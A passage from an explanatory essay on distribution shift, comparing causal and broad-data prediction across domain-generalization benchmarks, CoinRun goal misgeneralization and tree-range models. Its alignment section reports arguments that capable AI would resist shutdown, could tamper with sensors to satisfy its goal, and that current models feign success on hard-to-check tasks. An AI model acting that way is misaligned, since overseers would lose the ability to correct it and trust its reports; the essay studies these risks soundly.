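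A classifier trained on broad data may still rely on the background, because ordinary training minimizes the average error over all the data. If the background still matches the animal in 80% of the photographs, the classifier will probably give the background some weight and make extra mistakes in a place where cows mostly stand on sand. The data have to vary in whatever respect will change later, as they do for invariant causal prediction.

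### Ordinary training on pooled data

Domain generalization is the problem of training on several domains, such as different hospitals or styles of picture, and then predicting in a domain absent from training. By 2020 researchers had proposed many algorithms for it, some based on causal ideas. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), for example, looks for a representation of the data under which the same predictor is best in every training domain.

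Each research group chose its own datasets, networks and rules for picking the final model, so it was hard to compare the algorithms fairly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), built a common test suite called DomainBed. They included the simplest method, empirical risk minimization, which pools all the training data and minimizes the average error. On average it beat the best published results, even when they compared it with the best rival on each dataset. The margin could be tiny. On handwritten digits rotated by 15 degrees, an angle absent from training, empirical risk minimization scored 98.9% and a specialized method scored 98.7%. But the specialized methods were supposed to be clearly better, and Qiao and Low, in *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024), still saw no clear evidence that they were.

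These results are stronger evidence against the algorithms than against using causal structure. The causal variables in a photograph are hard to list, and an algorithm such as IRM may have failed to find them.

### Sixteen tests with hand-picked causes

Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), avoided this problem by using tables of personal information, where people can judge from existing research which columns are causes. Their 16 tasks include predicting income, unemployment, diabetes and readmission to hospital. Each dataset is divided into domains. In the diabetes task, the domains are racial groups, so a model trained on some groups has to predict for another.

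They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the reverse is hard to argue. A wider "arguably causal" set added features that plausibly affect the outcome, including those where the influence runs both ways. They called a feature "anti-causal" if the outcome almost certainly affects it and there is no good argument for the reverse. To sort the features, they consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner.

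For diabetes, 4 of the 25 features counted as causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The arguably causal set had 17, among them obesity, diet and exercise. These three affect diabetes, but people also change them after a diagnosis. The 6 anti-causal features included high blood pressure, high cholesterol and stroke.

Nastl and Hardt then trained about 42,000 models, from ensembles of decision trees to neural networks, on the different sets of features. In all 16 tasks, the models with every feature had the highest accuracy in both familiar and new domains, to within the error bars. The models with the arguably causal features also did at least as well as the strictly causal ones everywhere. In 7 of the 16 tasks, the strictly causal models did little more than predict the most common answer.

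Nastl and Hardt also did not find that causal models generally made up for their lower accuracy by losing less of it under distribution shift. In seven tasks, the models with all features lost significantly less accuracy than the causal ones. The causal models lost clearly less only when predicting deaths in hospital, and they did so by predicting the majority outcome for everyone. In 15 tasks, models with all features and models with the arguably causal features had indistinguishable accuracy losses, so the extra features did not generally make the models more fragile.

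Five of the tasks had anti-causal features. On their own, these features predicted no better than a constant guess in familiar domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in new domains. But adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks. Similarly, the sensor in the earlier river example remained worth using until it had lost about two thirds of its sensitivity.

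Algorithms that look for causes or invariant relations did not strengthen the case for causal structure. In the eight tasks with enough training domains to run methods such as IRM, none of these methods outperformed ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction identified causes in only one of the six tasks for which Nastl and Hardt report its results. PC, another discovery algorithm, identified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, which reverses the direction of causation.

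### How far the result reaches

Nastl and Hardt probably misclassified some features, so they trained another 468,000 models to test whether the errors affected their results. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features per task. Almost none of these feature sets did better than the full set. The exception was in the ASSISTments task, in which a model predicts whether a student will answer a question correctly. Accuracy in the new domain improved when they removed the feature recording which skill the question tested. That skill is clearly a cause of the student's success, so the one feature worth removing was among the study's best examples of a causal feature. Nastl and Hardt could not explain why removing it helped.

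As the snowpack example showed, the relation between an outcome and its causes is only sure to last if the model has all the causes, and these datasets surely lack many. Four features cannot cover every cause of diabetes, and in the two intensive-care tasks the strictly causal set had 5 features out of 7,491. The study therefore tests causal prediction as practitioners could carry it out. Nastl and Hardt say much the same. They do not dispute the theory but question whether its assumptions hold in data like these. The choice of features also mattered much less for diabetes, where all the sets scored within about one percentage point of one another, than for income, where scores in the new domain ranged from roughly 60% to 80%.

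They offer a simple explanation for why using everything worked. If the domains differ only by a covariate shift, with the same kinds of people in different proportions, the best predictor in one domain is also the best in every other. A flexible model with enough data will come close to that predictor.

Leaving out a feature can destroy this stability, even if the feature is not a cause. In an invented example, 30% of people with high blood pressure and 5% of everyone else have diabetes in every region. The overall rate of diabetes is then 15% in a region where 40% of people have high blood pressure, and 20% in a region where 60% do. A model that uses blood pressure gives the right probabilities in both regions. If a model is trained in the first region without that feature, it predicts 15% everywhere, which is too low for the second region.

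### Whether the tests contain harmful shifts

The causal side's best reply is that these tests rarely include the kind of change it warns about. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that a test can reveal dependence on an unstable correlation only if the correlation changes enough to hurt a model that relies on it. In an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, they wrote that the non-causal correlations must reverse in the new domain or become much weaker relative to the noise. After a milder change, a model that uses these correlations still performs better than one that does not.

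Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues also derived a way to recognize an unsuitable test, which involves training many models and plotting each one's accuracy in the familiar domain against its accuracy in the new one. On many benchmarks the points form a rising line, called "accuracy on the line", so models that do better in the familiar domain also do better in the new one. They proved that the line disappears when a test meets their condition. They then audited datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of shifts from real applications, and most still had the line. By their standard, most of the leading benchmarks cannot show whether a method protects against unstable correlations.

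Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a medical case where this would matter. In a set of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can score well, and would probably do so at a second hospital that treats patients the same way. But it would fail on the patients who need it, because they have not been diagnosed and so do not have a tube yet.

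This reply weakens the conclusion people drew from DomainBed, but the broad-data side can still argue that harmful reversals may be uncommon in practice if researchers mostly find none in shifts gathered from hospitals, wildlife cameras and websites. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues would say that the researchers collected the wrong shifts, and they recommend looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic. An audit of existing benchmarks can't show how often deployed models encounter a reversal.

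There is a risk of circularity here too, because someone who rejects every dataset on which ordinary training does well will be left with those on which it does badly. The condition avoids this because it concerns the data and not the winning method, but only if researchers can verify it separately, for instance by knowing that a hospital changed its practice. The absence of the line isn't enough to verify it. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that noisy data combined with nuisance features can also remove the line.

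In Nastl and Hardt's tables, adding anti-causal features helped in all five tasks, which suggests that those domains contained no severe reversal. Nastl and Hardt think it is now up to proponents of causal methods to produce real datasets where the methods succeed. They mention two candidates, predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospitals and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical record system.

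### Failures hidden by an average

A benchmark can have a rising line overall and still contain many examples on which the better models do worse. In a hypothetical test of 100 examples, model A gets 70% right on 60 of them and model B gets 60%. On the other 40, A gets 50% right and B gets 90%. B gets more right overall, 72 to 62, although it is less accurate on the group of 60.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups in seven test sets. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each model got right. Let $s_j$ be 1 if example $j$ belongs to the chosen subset and 0 if not. Their method, OODSelect, looks for the subset of a given size $S$ that solves

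$$\min_{s}\ \mathrm{corr}\big(a^{\rm old},\, a^{\rm new}(s)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j s_j = S,$$

where $a^{\rm old}$ lists the models' accuracies in the familiar domain and $a^{\rm new}(s)$ their accuracies on the subset, both after a standard rescaling. Nobody could check every subset of 70,000 X-rays. The method therefore lets each $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1, adds a penalty for straying from the required size, and improves the selection step by step.

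The table gives the largest subset of each test set whose correlation they count as negative, meaning −0.3 or below. The last column uses only the models' ranks, so a few extreme models affect it less.

| Test set | Correlation, all examples | Largest negative subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
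| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday objects | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Only the chest X-rays clearly pass the halfway mark. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues say that using ranks leaves their conclusions unchanged, but the rank correlation is positive for the sketches and hospital 5. A minority of unusual models may account for the negative figure there.

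### Whether selection could produce the result

If two models make different mistakes, the worse model usually gets some examples right that the better one gets wrong, so anyone choosing the test examples can reverse the models' ranking by including enough of those. A negative correlation among the same models that guided the selection would therefore mean very little.

To guard against selecting chance disagreements, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues chose the examples using 60% of the models, tuned the search on another 20%, and measured the correlations in the table on the remaining 20%. Chance disagreements would not carry over to models that played no part in the selection. When they selected examples with some families of networks and measured with others, the strength of the correlation changed, but it remained negative for the chest X-rays. Random subsets of any substantial size kept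 the positive correlation, and subsets of the most often misclassified examples mostly gave correlations near zero or above, so general difficulty does not explain the negative correlations.

Chance doesn't explain it either, at least for the X-rays. But the better models might differ from the worse ones in some way unrelated to unstable correlations. If they called more X-rays abnormal, for example, they would do worse on any subset with many normal ones. The figures rule out this simplest version, since 39% of the X-rays in the subset had no abnormal finding, against 38% in the full set. There was a real but modest difference in the share of patients with certain pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs. They made up 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set. For the photographs, the team asked AI models to describe what set the subsets apart and got no consistent answer.

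The team also made the selection using the same test examples on which it measured the correlation, so a fresh batch of patients might contain a smaller share of such cases. Nobody ran a causal predictor on the subsets, so the study shows a weakness in ordinary training but doesn't show that causal structure would fix it.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which learn from very large collections of captioned pictures, without training them on the familiar domains. On the selected image subsets, the correlation was again positive, between 0.62 and 1.00. This could be taken to favour broad data, but they warn against reading it as robustness, because the familiar and new examples may all have been unfamiliar to these models, or the models may have seen all of them in training.

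### When a few new examples are enough

So far the modeller has had to choose a predictor without any labelled examples from the new conditions. The skin-cancer example of Kostin and colleagues shows what each choice is worth and how many such examples it takes to choose well. The outcome $Y$ has two causes, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and two symptoms, $X_3$ and $X_4$:

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + U_Y, \qquad X_3 = Y + U_3, \qquad X_4 = Y + U_4 .$$

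All the noise terms have variance 1. In the new population, both causes and the first symptom shift by an amount $t$, while the symptom $X_4$ keeps its old relation to the disease. A model that uses only the causes has a mean squared error of 1 whatever $t$ is. Adding $X_4$ halves the error to 0.5. A model that uses everything has an error of $1/3 + t^2/9$, because it gives the shifted symptom a weight of one third.

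| Shift $t$ | All features | Causes and stable symptom | Difference $\Delta$ | $1/\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 18 |
| 1.2 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.007 | 150 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1 |

Using all the variables is best until the shift $t$ reaches about 1.22 standard deviations of the noise, and it remains better than using the causes alone until about 2.45. Discarding both symptoms is never best here, because one of them is stable.

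Incomplete causal knowledge can be worse than none. If two training populations differ only in $X_1$, invariant causal prediction identifies $X_1$ but misses $X_2$. From the equations, a model that uses only $X_1$ has an error of $2 + t^2$, which is higher at every value of $t$ than the error of a model that uses all the features.

The last column of the table gives the order of magnitude of the number of new examples needed to tell the two models apart. Kostin and colleagues' threshold is $\log M / n$, for $M$ candidates and $n$ new examples. Four features have 16 possible subsets, so with 16 candidates and 100 new examples the threshold is about 0.03. With 1,000 candidates it is about 0.07. These figures leave out constants that depend on the problem. The method also needs a minimum number of examples that grows with the number of features, so a single example would not be enough at $t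 = 3$.

Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new examples may require a much larger difference, about $\sqrt{\log M / n}$. With 16 candidates and a difference of 0.05, that means about 1,100 examples instead of 55. To reduce this number, Kostin and colleagues first fit a model to some of the new examples alone and drop every candidate too far from it. They then combine the remaining candidates, drop those too far from the combination, and repeat. If no candidate survives the first step, they use the model fitted to the new examples, so poor causal knowledge does little damage.

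They proved the matching limit on all methods only for two candidates. If $n$ is below some constant divided by $\Delta$, every method has, in some situations, a fixed chance of an excess error of at least $\Delta/8$. It remains open whether the $\log M$ factor is unavoidable with many candidates. The limit has modest consequences, because choosing the wrong one of two candidates adds only $\Delta$ to the error. With 100 new examples, the differences that no method can reliably detect are on the order of 0.01, when the noise has variance 1.

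### Which shifts favour which side

Broad data and all available features are the better choice when the new conditions contain familiar cases in new proportions, or when the non-causal relations weaken only moderately. Nastl and Hardt's tasks seem to be of this kind. In their simulations, as in theory, causal features outperform the full set only after a strong shift.

Causal knowledge is more useful when someone has a specific reason to expect a relation to break, as with the chest tube, and has no labelled examples from the new conditions to check it with. How that knowledge enters the model still matters. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports experiments in which researchers planted a false clue in medical data and reversed it in the test domain. Specialized algorithms clearly beat ordinary training only when the clue was so strong that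 ordinary training relied on it completely and did worse than chance after the reversal. The specialized algorithms still did far worse than an ordinary model trained without the clue, so a designer who knew which clue to remove would have gained more by removing it than by leaving an algorithm to discover it.

The original CoinRun training is an extreme case of the same kind. Placing the coin randomly helped, which supports the case for varied data, but someone had to realize that the coin's position needed to vary.

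## The view that better prediction leaves the objective open

Hydrologists choose a river model's target, the flow at a particular gauge, before they fit the model. If the model puts the spring flood two weeks early, they can see the error in the gauge readings and correct the model. Almost all the environmental evidence on distribution shift consists of errors like this, measured against a fixed target. People who hold the third view accept that evidence but doubt that it bears on goals. In CoinRun, the designers supplied rewards, and the agent's goal was whatever those rewards happened to produce. Langosco and colleagues separate capabilities from goals in much the same way. Capabilities roughly correspond to an understanding of how the environment works, and goals to an understanding of the reward function.

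### Two goals and 1,000 levels

Suppose an agent trains on 1,000 levels, all with the coin at the far end. Someone who has seen the data $D$ from all of them, including every reward, wants to know whether the goal behind the rewards is "reach the coin" or "reach the end". Bayes' rule gives the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{coin}\mid D)}{P(\text{end}\mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{coin})}{P(\text{end})}\times\frac{P(D\mid\text{coin})}{P(D\mid\text{end})}.$$

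Both goals predict the same reward in every level, so the last fraction equals 1. If the odds were 1 to 4 against the coin at the start, they stay at 1 to 4 no matter how many levels follow.

Adding a perfect causal model of the level's dynamics leaves the odds at 1 to 4. The model gives the exact probability of each next state after each action, including how far a jump carries and where an enemy will turn. But it doesn't specify which states earn reward, so both goals still predict the data equally well.

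This observer could identify the goal from a single level with the coin halfway along, because touching the coin would earn the reward and reaching the end would not. Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent to raise its average reward rather than inferring the goal, so a rare kind of level has little influence. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 levels separate the two goals, and the maximum reward per level is 1. An agent that always runs to the end still earns full reward in the other 980, so the wrong goal lowers its average by at most 0.02, and by less if it sometimes bumps into the coin on the way. An agent that falls into a pit in one level out of ten loses 0.1, so it has at least five times as much to gain from better jumping as from a better goal.

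Abdel Sadek and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels that separate the intended goal from the proxy, and suppose training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average reward. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy meets that standard in training and still pursues the proxy goal perfectly after the shift. The theorem shows that such a policy exists but not that training will find it, and in practice the share of separating levels needed to avoid the problem varies widely. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels made the agent much more likely to pursue the coin. In two of the three maze games that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, ordinary training failed until about 10% of levels separated the goals. In the third, 1% was enough. They assume that the reward is correct in these rare levels, but designers often write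 rewards with ordinary cases in mind.

### What breaks the tie

When two goals fit the data equally well, something in the learner determines which one it learns. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and therefore behave differently on other data. They conclude that standard testing can't establish that a widely deployed system is safe.

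Langosco and colleagues expected agents to prefer proxies that are easier to learn because they involve simpler features or give more frequent feedback. In one of their mazes, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. They then tested it with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in training had favoured colour over shape.

The blog post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) suggests, without experiments, that training might favor simple goals because they may fix fewer of a network's parameters, so more settings of the network produce them. In a network with three parameters, a goal that fixes one leaves a surface of solutions, while a goal that fixes two leaves only a line, which a search is less likely to hit. The post also describes an agent that at first chopped down every tree it could and later learned to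 stop when about six were left, which let the trees grow back. So an agent can learn a more complicated policy when the simple one gets less reward.

In language models, earlier training can affect the outcome too. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about their intended values before the usual fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. This corresponds to changing the starting odds in the two-goal example. But the effect may not generalize far. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results with a similar method. The documents affected behaviour close to the training distribution, but on more realistic chat and agent tests, a model trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same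 as one trained on documents about misaligned AI.

### Whether capabilities or alignment generalize further

AI safety researchers have argued about this asymmetry for years, mostly with much more powerful systems in mind. They use "alignment" for the match between a system's goals and the ones its designers intended. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that capabilities generalize further than alignment.

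Soares compares good capabilities to an "attractor well". Systems trained on many different tasks learn the same lessons about thinking accurately, so many kinds of training lead to similar capabilities. But the system's goal is a "free parameter" of the well, and nothing comparably strong pulls it towards what the designers intended. Soares's main example is evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever led our ancestors to reproduce, and it gave them hunger and a desire for sex. When humans became capable enough to understand reproduction, they kept these desires and invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing.

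Soares also expects greater capability to damage alignment that had seemed secure. A system that plans well will see that being switched off would prevent it from achieving almost any goal, so it has a reason to resist, even if it accepted shutdown during training.

Eliezer Yudkowsky explains the asymmetry in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* by arguing that "reality hits back" at wrong beliefs. When a system has a false belief, its predictions fail and training corrects the belief. But a goal that fits every training case and goes wrong elsewhere produces no failed predictions, so training doesn't correct it.

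*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay written at the interpretability company Goodfire AI, extends this to what happens after training. A model might learn the false rule that answers to logarithm problems usually begin with a 2. If it uses the rule in a bridge simulation, the simulation will give bad results, and the model can trace the error and fix it. If flawed training instead teaches a model to be nice and also to make people dependent on it, the model may notice the second desire, but it will judge that desire by its current values and may find nothing wrong with it. The essay concedes that a model might want to have the values its trainers intended. But trainers would first have to instil that desire and make it strong enough to override the others.

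One reply is that developers can also correct a model's objective, by collecting human judgements of its behaviour and training against whatever people dislike, and that they can put enormous effort into this. MIRI answers that human raters make systematic errors, so a model that learns perfectly from them learns the errors too. Feedback also has to cover the situations where goals diverge, so no amount of careful rating would have helped in the 1,000 levels.

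Millidge, in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), argues the reverse of Soares's claim. Judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Developers often get a working reward model by adding a small component to a large language model, which suggests that the language model already represents most of what the judgement requires. Human writing is full of discussion of values, so a model trained on it learns about them too. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can also assume that it is bad, but no equally simple rule exists for acting competently under uncertainty. Millidge adds that young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it.

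These are good reasons to expect that capable systems will understand human values. Soares would probably accept most of them, since he says that good answers to moral questions are little evidence of alignment. He is concerned with what a system pursues, and a system can know that people would disapprove of an outcome and pursue it anyway.

The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether a system's judgement controls its actions. Millidge thinks it is trivial to make a planner act on a given value function, but admits not fully understanding how to instil values in the parts of a system that act without planning. The CoinRun agent acted without planning and, as the permeable wall showed, its reward estimates did not control its movements. One commenter on Soares's post points out that evolution selected behaviour directly, whereas designers can build an AI that learns a world model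 and a reward function separately, then plans using both. The commenter expects goals to generalize better in such a system, though "not nearly enough to solve the problem". Millidge also acknowledges that a powerful policy trained directly against a weaker reward model may find and exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Evidence from current systems is suggestive at best. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes models that aim for apparent success and barely seem to try on tasks that are hard to check. Doing a task well and appearing to do it well earn the same reward whenever the grader catches every failure, much like reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. But this account relies heavily on personal impressions. As it acknowledges, training may also have rewarded the appearance of success, in which case the models learned the objective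 that was rewarded and the fault lies in the reward.

### Reward has causes of its own

The structural side's best answer is that the Bayesian calculation left something out. The causal model in that example covered the level's dynamics but not the reward. Reward is also a variable with causes. Let $C$ be 1 if the agent touches the coin and 0 otherwise, and let $E$ be 1 if it reaches the end. CoinRun's reward is

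$$R = 10\,C,$$

and $E$ does not appear in the equation. A goal is a function of variables too, so a designer can restrict which ones it may depend on. If the agent's goal can depend only on $C$, "reach the end" is no longer a possible goal, and its starting probability is zero. The data still can't separate the two goals, but they no longer have to.

This answer works if the designer knows the causes of reward. It doesn't work if the system has to discover them from the same 1,000 levels, where $C$ and $E$ are always equal. The rule

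$$R = 10\,\big(wC + (1-w)E\big)$$

then fits the data perfectly for every value of $w$. The table gives the reward for three of these values.

| Rule | Coin at the end (training) | Coin touched, end not reached | End reached, coin not touched |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w=1$: only the coin matters | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| $w=0.5$: both matter equally | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| $w=0$: only the end matters | 10 | 0 | 10 |

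Unlike a passive observer, an agent can experiment, and experiments are the standard way to find causes. But in these levels the agent can either touch the coin and reach the end or do neither, so no experiment it runs can fill in the last two columns. To fill them in, someone has to move the coin or tell the system what causes the reward.

The designers of a video game can read the causes of reward from the code they wrote, but there is no such code when the reward comes from people comparing two answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that many reward functions explain the same comparisons, and that collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't fix this. A feature that doesn't affect quality can therefore look just like one that does. Length is difficult because a longer answer may contain more useful information or only more words. Lamparth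 and colleagues say that separating the two requires interventions, reliable "gold" labels, or an assumption that some relation stays the same across conditions. Causal reward models, which try to separate the features that make an answer good from those that only accompany good answers, rely on additions of this kind.

Even with the right graph, restricting a goal to the causes of reward may not be enough. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect keys and open chests, with a reward for each chest and one key needed to open it. Ignoring time limits, the number of rewards is

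$$\min(\text{keys collected},\ \text{chests reached}).$$

Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with twice as many chests as keys, so every key led to another reward. They then reversed the ratio, which made half the keys useless. The agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests.

Keys cause reward, because the agent can't open a chest without one, so a rule that admits every cause of reward would admit "collect keys" as a goal. CoinRun has the same problem. In its training levels, moving to the end makes the agent touch the coin, which causes the reward, so position is an indirect cause. The rule has to admit only the direct cause, which is opening a chest in one game and touching the coin in the other. The agent still needs to value keys as a means, but it should stop collecting them when there are no chests left to open.

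### Three places to put structure

A designer can build causal structure into the model of the world, into the variables the goal may depend on, or into the reward.

Structure in the world model helps the system predict what its actions will do. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that copes with enough distribution shifts must have learned a causal model. Their theorem concerns this kind of predictive knowledge, as does most of the environmental evidence. In the two-goal example, this knowledge makes the agent more competent but doesn't change the odds between the goals.

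Structure in the goal's variables can change those odds, as the restriction to $C$ did. But an agent that sees only pixels has to learn what counts as a coin, and the ambiguity can return at that step. In the maze with the yellow line, a designer might restrict the goal to "touch the line". If the agent had learned to recognize lines by their colour, it would still choose the yellow gem. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that nobody knows how to use training to direct a system's goals at particular things in the world, rather than at its sensory inputs or the reward signal. An agent whose goal is defined on a webcam image, for example, can satisfy it by tampering with the webcam.

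The policy also has to depend on the restricted goal. If a designer adds a well-defined coin variable but lets the network choose its actions from the full image, the network can still learn to run to the right.

CoinRun's reward already had structure, but this did not help because the agent never had access to the equation $R = 10\,C$. It received only the resulting numbers, and $R = 10\,E$ would have produced the same ones. A planner that could use the equation could imagine several routes with its world model, score each by whether it touched the coin, and take the best. It would then go to the coin wherever it was, provided that it could recognize the coin and that its world model was accurate enough to find a route.

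## Is it the structure or the calibration that helps? Evidence from plant ranges

Ecologists who want to know where beech will grow in 2080 can choose between two kinds of model. A statistical model, called a correlative species distribution model, relates where the tree grows today to the climate and soil there. A mechanistic model calculates whether a tree in a given place would survive, grow and set seed. Many ecologists expect mechanistic models to predict better in an unfamiliar climate, but there are two different reasons why they might.

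One reason is their equations. Frost harms open leaves more than closed buds, so damage depends on when leaves open. A model with an equation for leaf opening can calculate that a cold spring delays the leaves and protects them from a late frost, even if that combination of temperatures occurs nowhere in Europe today. A regression on winter temperature can't represent this effect of spring temperature.

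The other reason is that their parameters can come from experiments. Researchers have measured how much frost leaves tolerate, kept rain off plots of forest and raised the carbon dioxide around trees. A mechanistic model calibrated on such experiments contains information about conditions that no map of present-day forests covers. If that is why it does well, its success is as much evidence for the value of broad data as for the value of built-in structure.

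### Twelve thousand years of European trees

In *Paleorecords Reveal Biological Mechanisms Crucial for Reliable Species Range Shift Projections*, Van der Meersch, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) separated these two explanations by calibrating the same mechanistic models in two ways. For the "expert" versions, they measured parameters directly, took them from the literature or fitted them to observations of the process itself. For the "fitted" versions, they kept the equations but chose the parameter values that best reproduced where the trees grow today. The statistical models learned from the same kind of data. The fitted versions should therefore hold up better than the statistical models if the equations matter, and do as badly if only the measurements matter.

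They used two mechanistic models, PHENOFIT and CASTANEA. PHENOFIT has about 30 parameters and calculates when a tree's leaves, flowers and fruit develop, how much frost and drought damage them, and how likely the tree is to survive and reproduce. CASTANEA has about 80 parameters and follows carbon and water through photosynthesis, respiration and growth. The five statistical models included two regression methods, two methods based on decision trees, and MaxEnt, the most widely used program of this kind. Their inputs were four climate variables, such as the minimum temperature of the coldest month, and two soil properties.

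The team calibrated the models on the climate of 1970 to 2000, then ran them on simulated climates at 250-year intervals over the past 12,000 years. Trees take time to spread into newly suitable land, so the team applied the same migration model to every map of suitable places. They compared the results with fossil pollen from beech, fir, deciduous oaks and evergreen oaks.

Their score, the Sørensen index, counts correct presences ($TP$), false presences ($FP$) and missed presences ($FN$):

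$$\text{score} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

Predicting too wide a range lowers the score. Suppose beech pollen occurs at 100 of 400 sites. A model that finds 60 of those sites and wrongly adds 20 others scores 0.67, while a model that predicts beech at all 400 scores 0.40.

The team measured how far each past climate differed from that of the twentieth century on a scale from 0, for complete overlap in seasonal temperature and rainfall, to 1, for none. All the models did worse as this dissimilarity increased, but at different rates:

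| Model type | Parameters set from | Slope of score against dissimilarity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Present-day occurrences | −11.0 | −13.2 to −8.91 |
| Fitted mechanistic | Present-day occurrences | −6.07 | −8.62 to −3.55 |
| Expert mechanistic | Measurements and literature | −4.44 | −7.07 to −1.77 |

Regressions of this type normally use a log-odds scale. On that scale, an increase of 0.1 in dissimilarity would lower a score of 0.50 to about 0.25 for a statistical model, 0.35 for a fitted mechanistic model and 0.39 for an expert one.

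Replacing the statistical models with mechanistic equations, still calibrated on occurrences, made the slope shallower by about 4.9. Replacing the fitted parameters with expert ones made it shallower by only another 1.6, and those two intervals overlap widely. So most of the advantage seems to come from the structure.

Before 8,200 years ago, both the expert and fitted versions of the mechanistic models scored clearly higher than the statistical models. After that, the statistical models did not differ significantly from either version, although they matched today's ranges more closely. The fitted versions scored about the same as the expert ones in the earlier period and higher in the later one, so the expert parameters did not detectably improve accuracy in either period.

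Van der Meersch and colleagues suggest several reasons why expert parameters can be wrong. A value measured in a laboratory may not hold in a forest. Because trees adapt to local conditions, a value measured at a few sites may not hold across the whole range. Some quantities, such as those governing bud dormancy, are very hard to measure. Parameters are also a problem in river models.

But the comparison doesn't fully isolate the form of the equations, because the mechanistic models also used daily weather, while the statistical models used a few summaries of it. The choice of variables is a kind of built-in structure, so the result still supports structure in the broad sense. Experiments also helped scientists work out the equations, so the fitted versions benefited from experimental knowledge even though none of their parameter values came directly from a laboratory.

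### How much depends on the starting point

The climate differed most from today's between 12,000 and 11,750 years ago, when dissimilarity was about 0.45 to 0.55, close to the level projected for the end of this century. Rapid warming then brought dissimilarity below 0.3 by 11,500 years ago. When the team started the migration at that point or later, the statistical and mechanistic models predicted the pollen about equally well.

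The advantage of the mechanistic models thus depends on one short, cold episode. Each model had to predict where the trees grew at the start, and the migration model spread them from there. Some models placed no evergreen oaks in southern Spain, which cut off an important migration route and left large areas without the trees thousands of years later. Many of the later scores therefore partly reflect the same early mistake, and the intervals around the slopes may make the evidence look more independent than it is. The team also could not check the starting maps against pollen.

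Forecasts for this century start from a known distribution and move into less familiar climates, whereas the hindcast started from an uncertain distribution and moved into more familiar ones. The direction of the change also matters, because a model that handles frost well may still be wrong about extreme heat. The most unfamiliar past climate was colder than today's, but a hotter climate can have the same dissimilarity score.

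There are other reasons for caution. The past climate was simulated, and the mechanistic models needed daily weather, which a program generated from monthly values. The migration model left out very rare long-distance seed dispersal and human influence, and no model simulated deciduous oaks reaching the British Isles before rising seas opened the Strait of Dover. The advantage also varied among the four groups of trees. The statistical models lost accuracy much faster for deciduous oaks, but all the models declined about equally for beech, and none did well for evergreen oaks. These trees are also unusually well studied, and nobody could have written the equations without that knowledge.

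### Australian trees in other countries

An earlier study tested whether structure helps models predict plant ranges in new places. Higgins, Larcombe and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive ability of a process‐based versus a correlative species distribution model*, gave both kinds of model the same inputs and fitted them to 664 species of eucalypt and acacia in their native Australia. They then tested the models on the 46 species with enough records from other countries.

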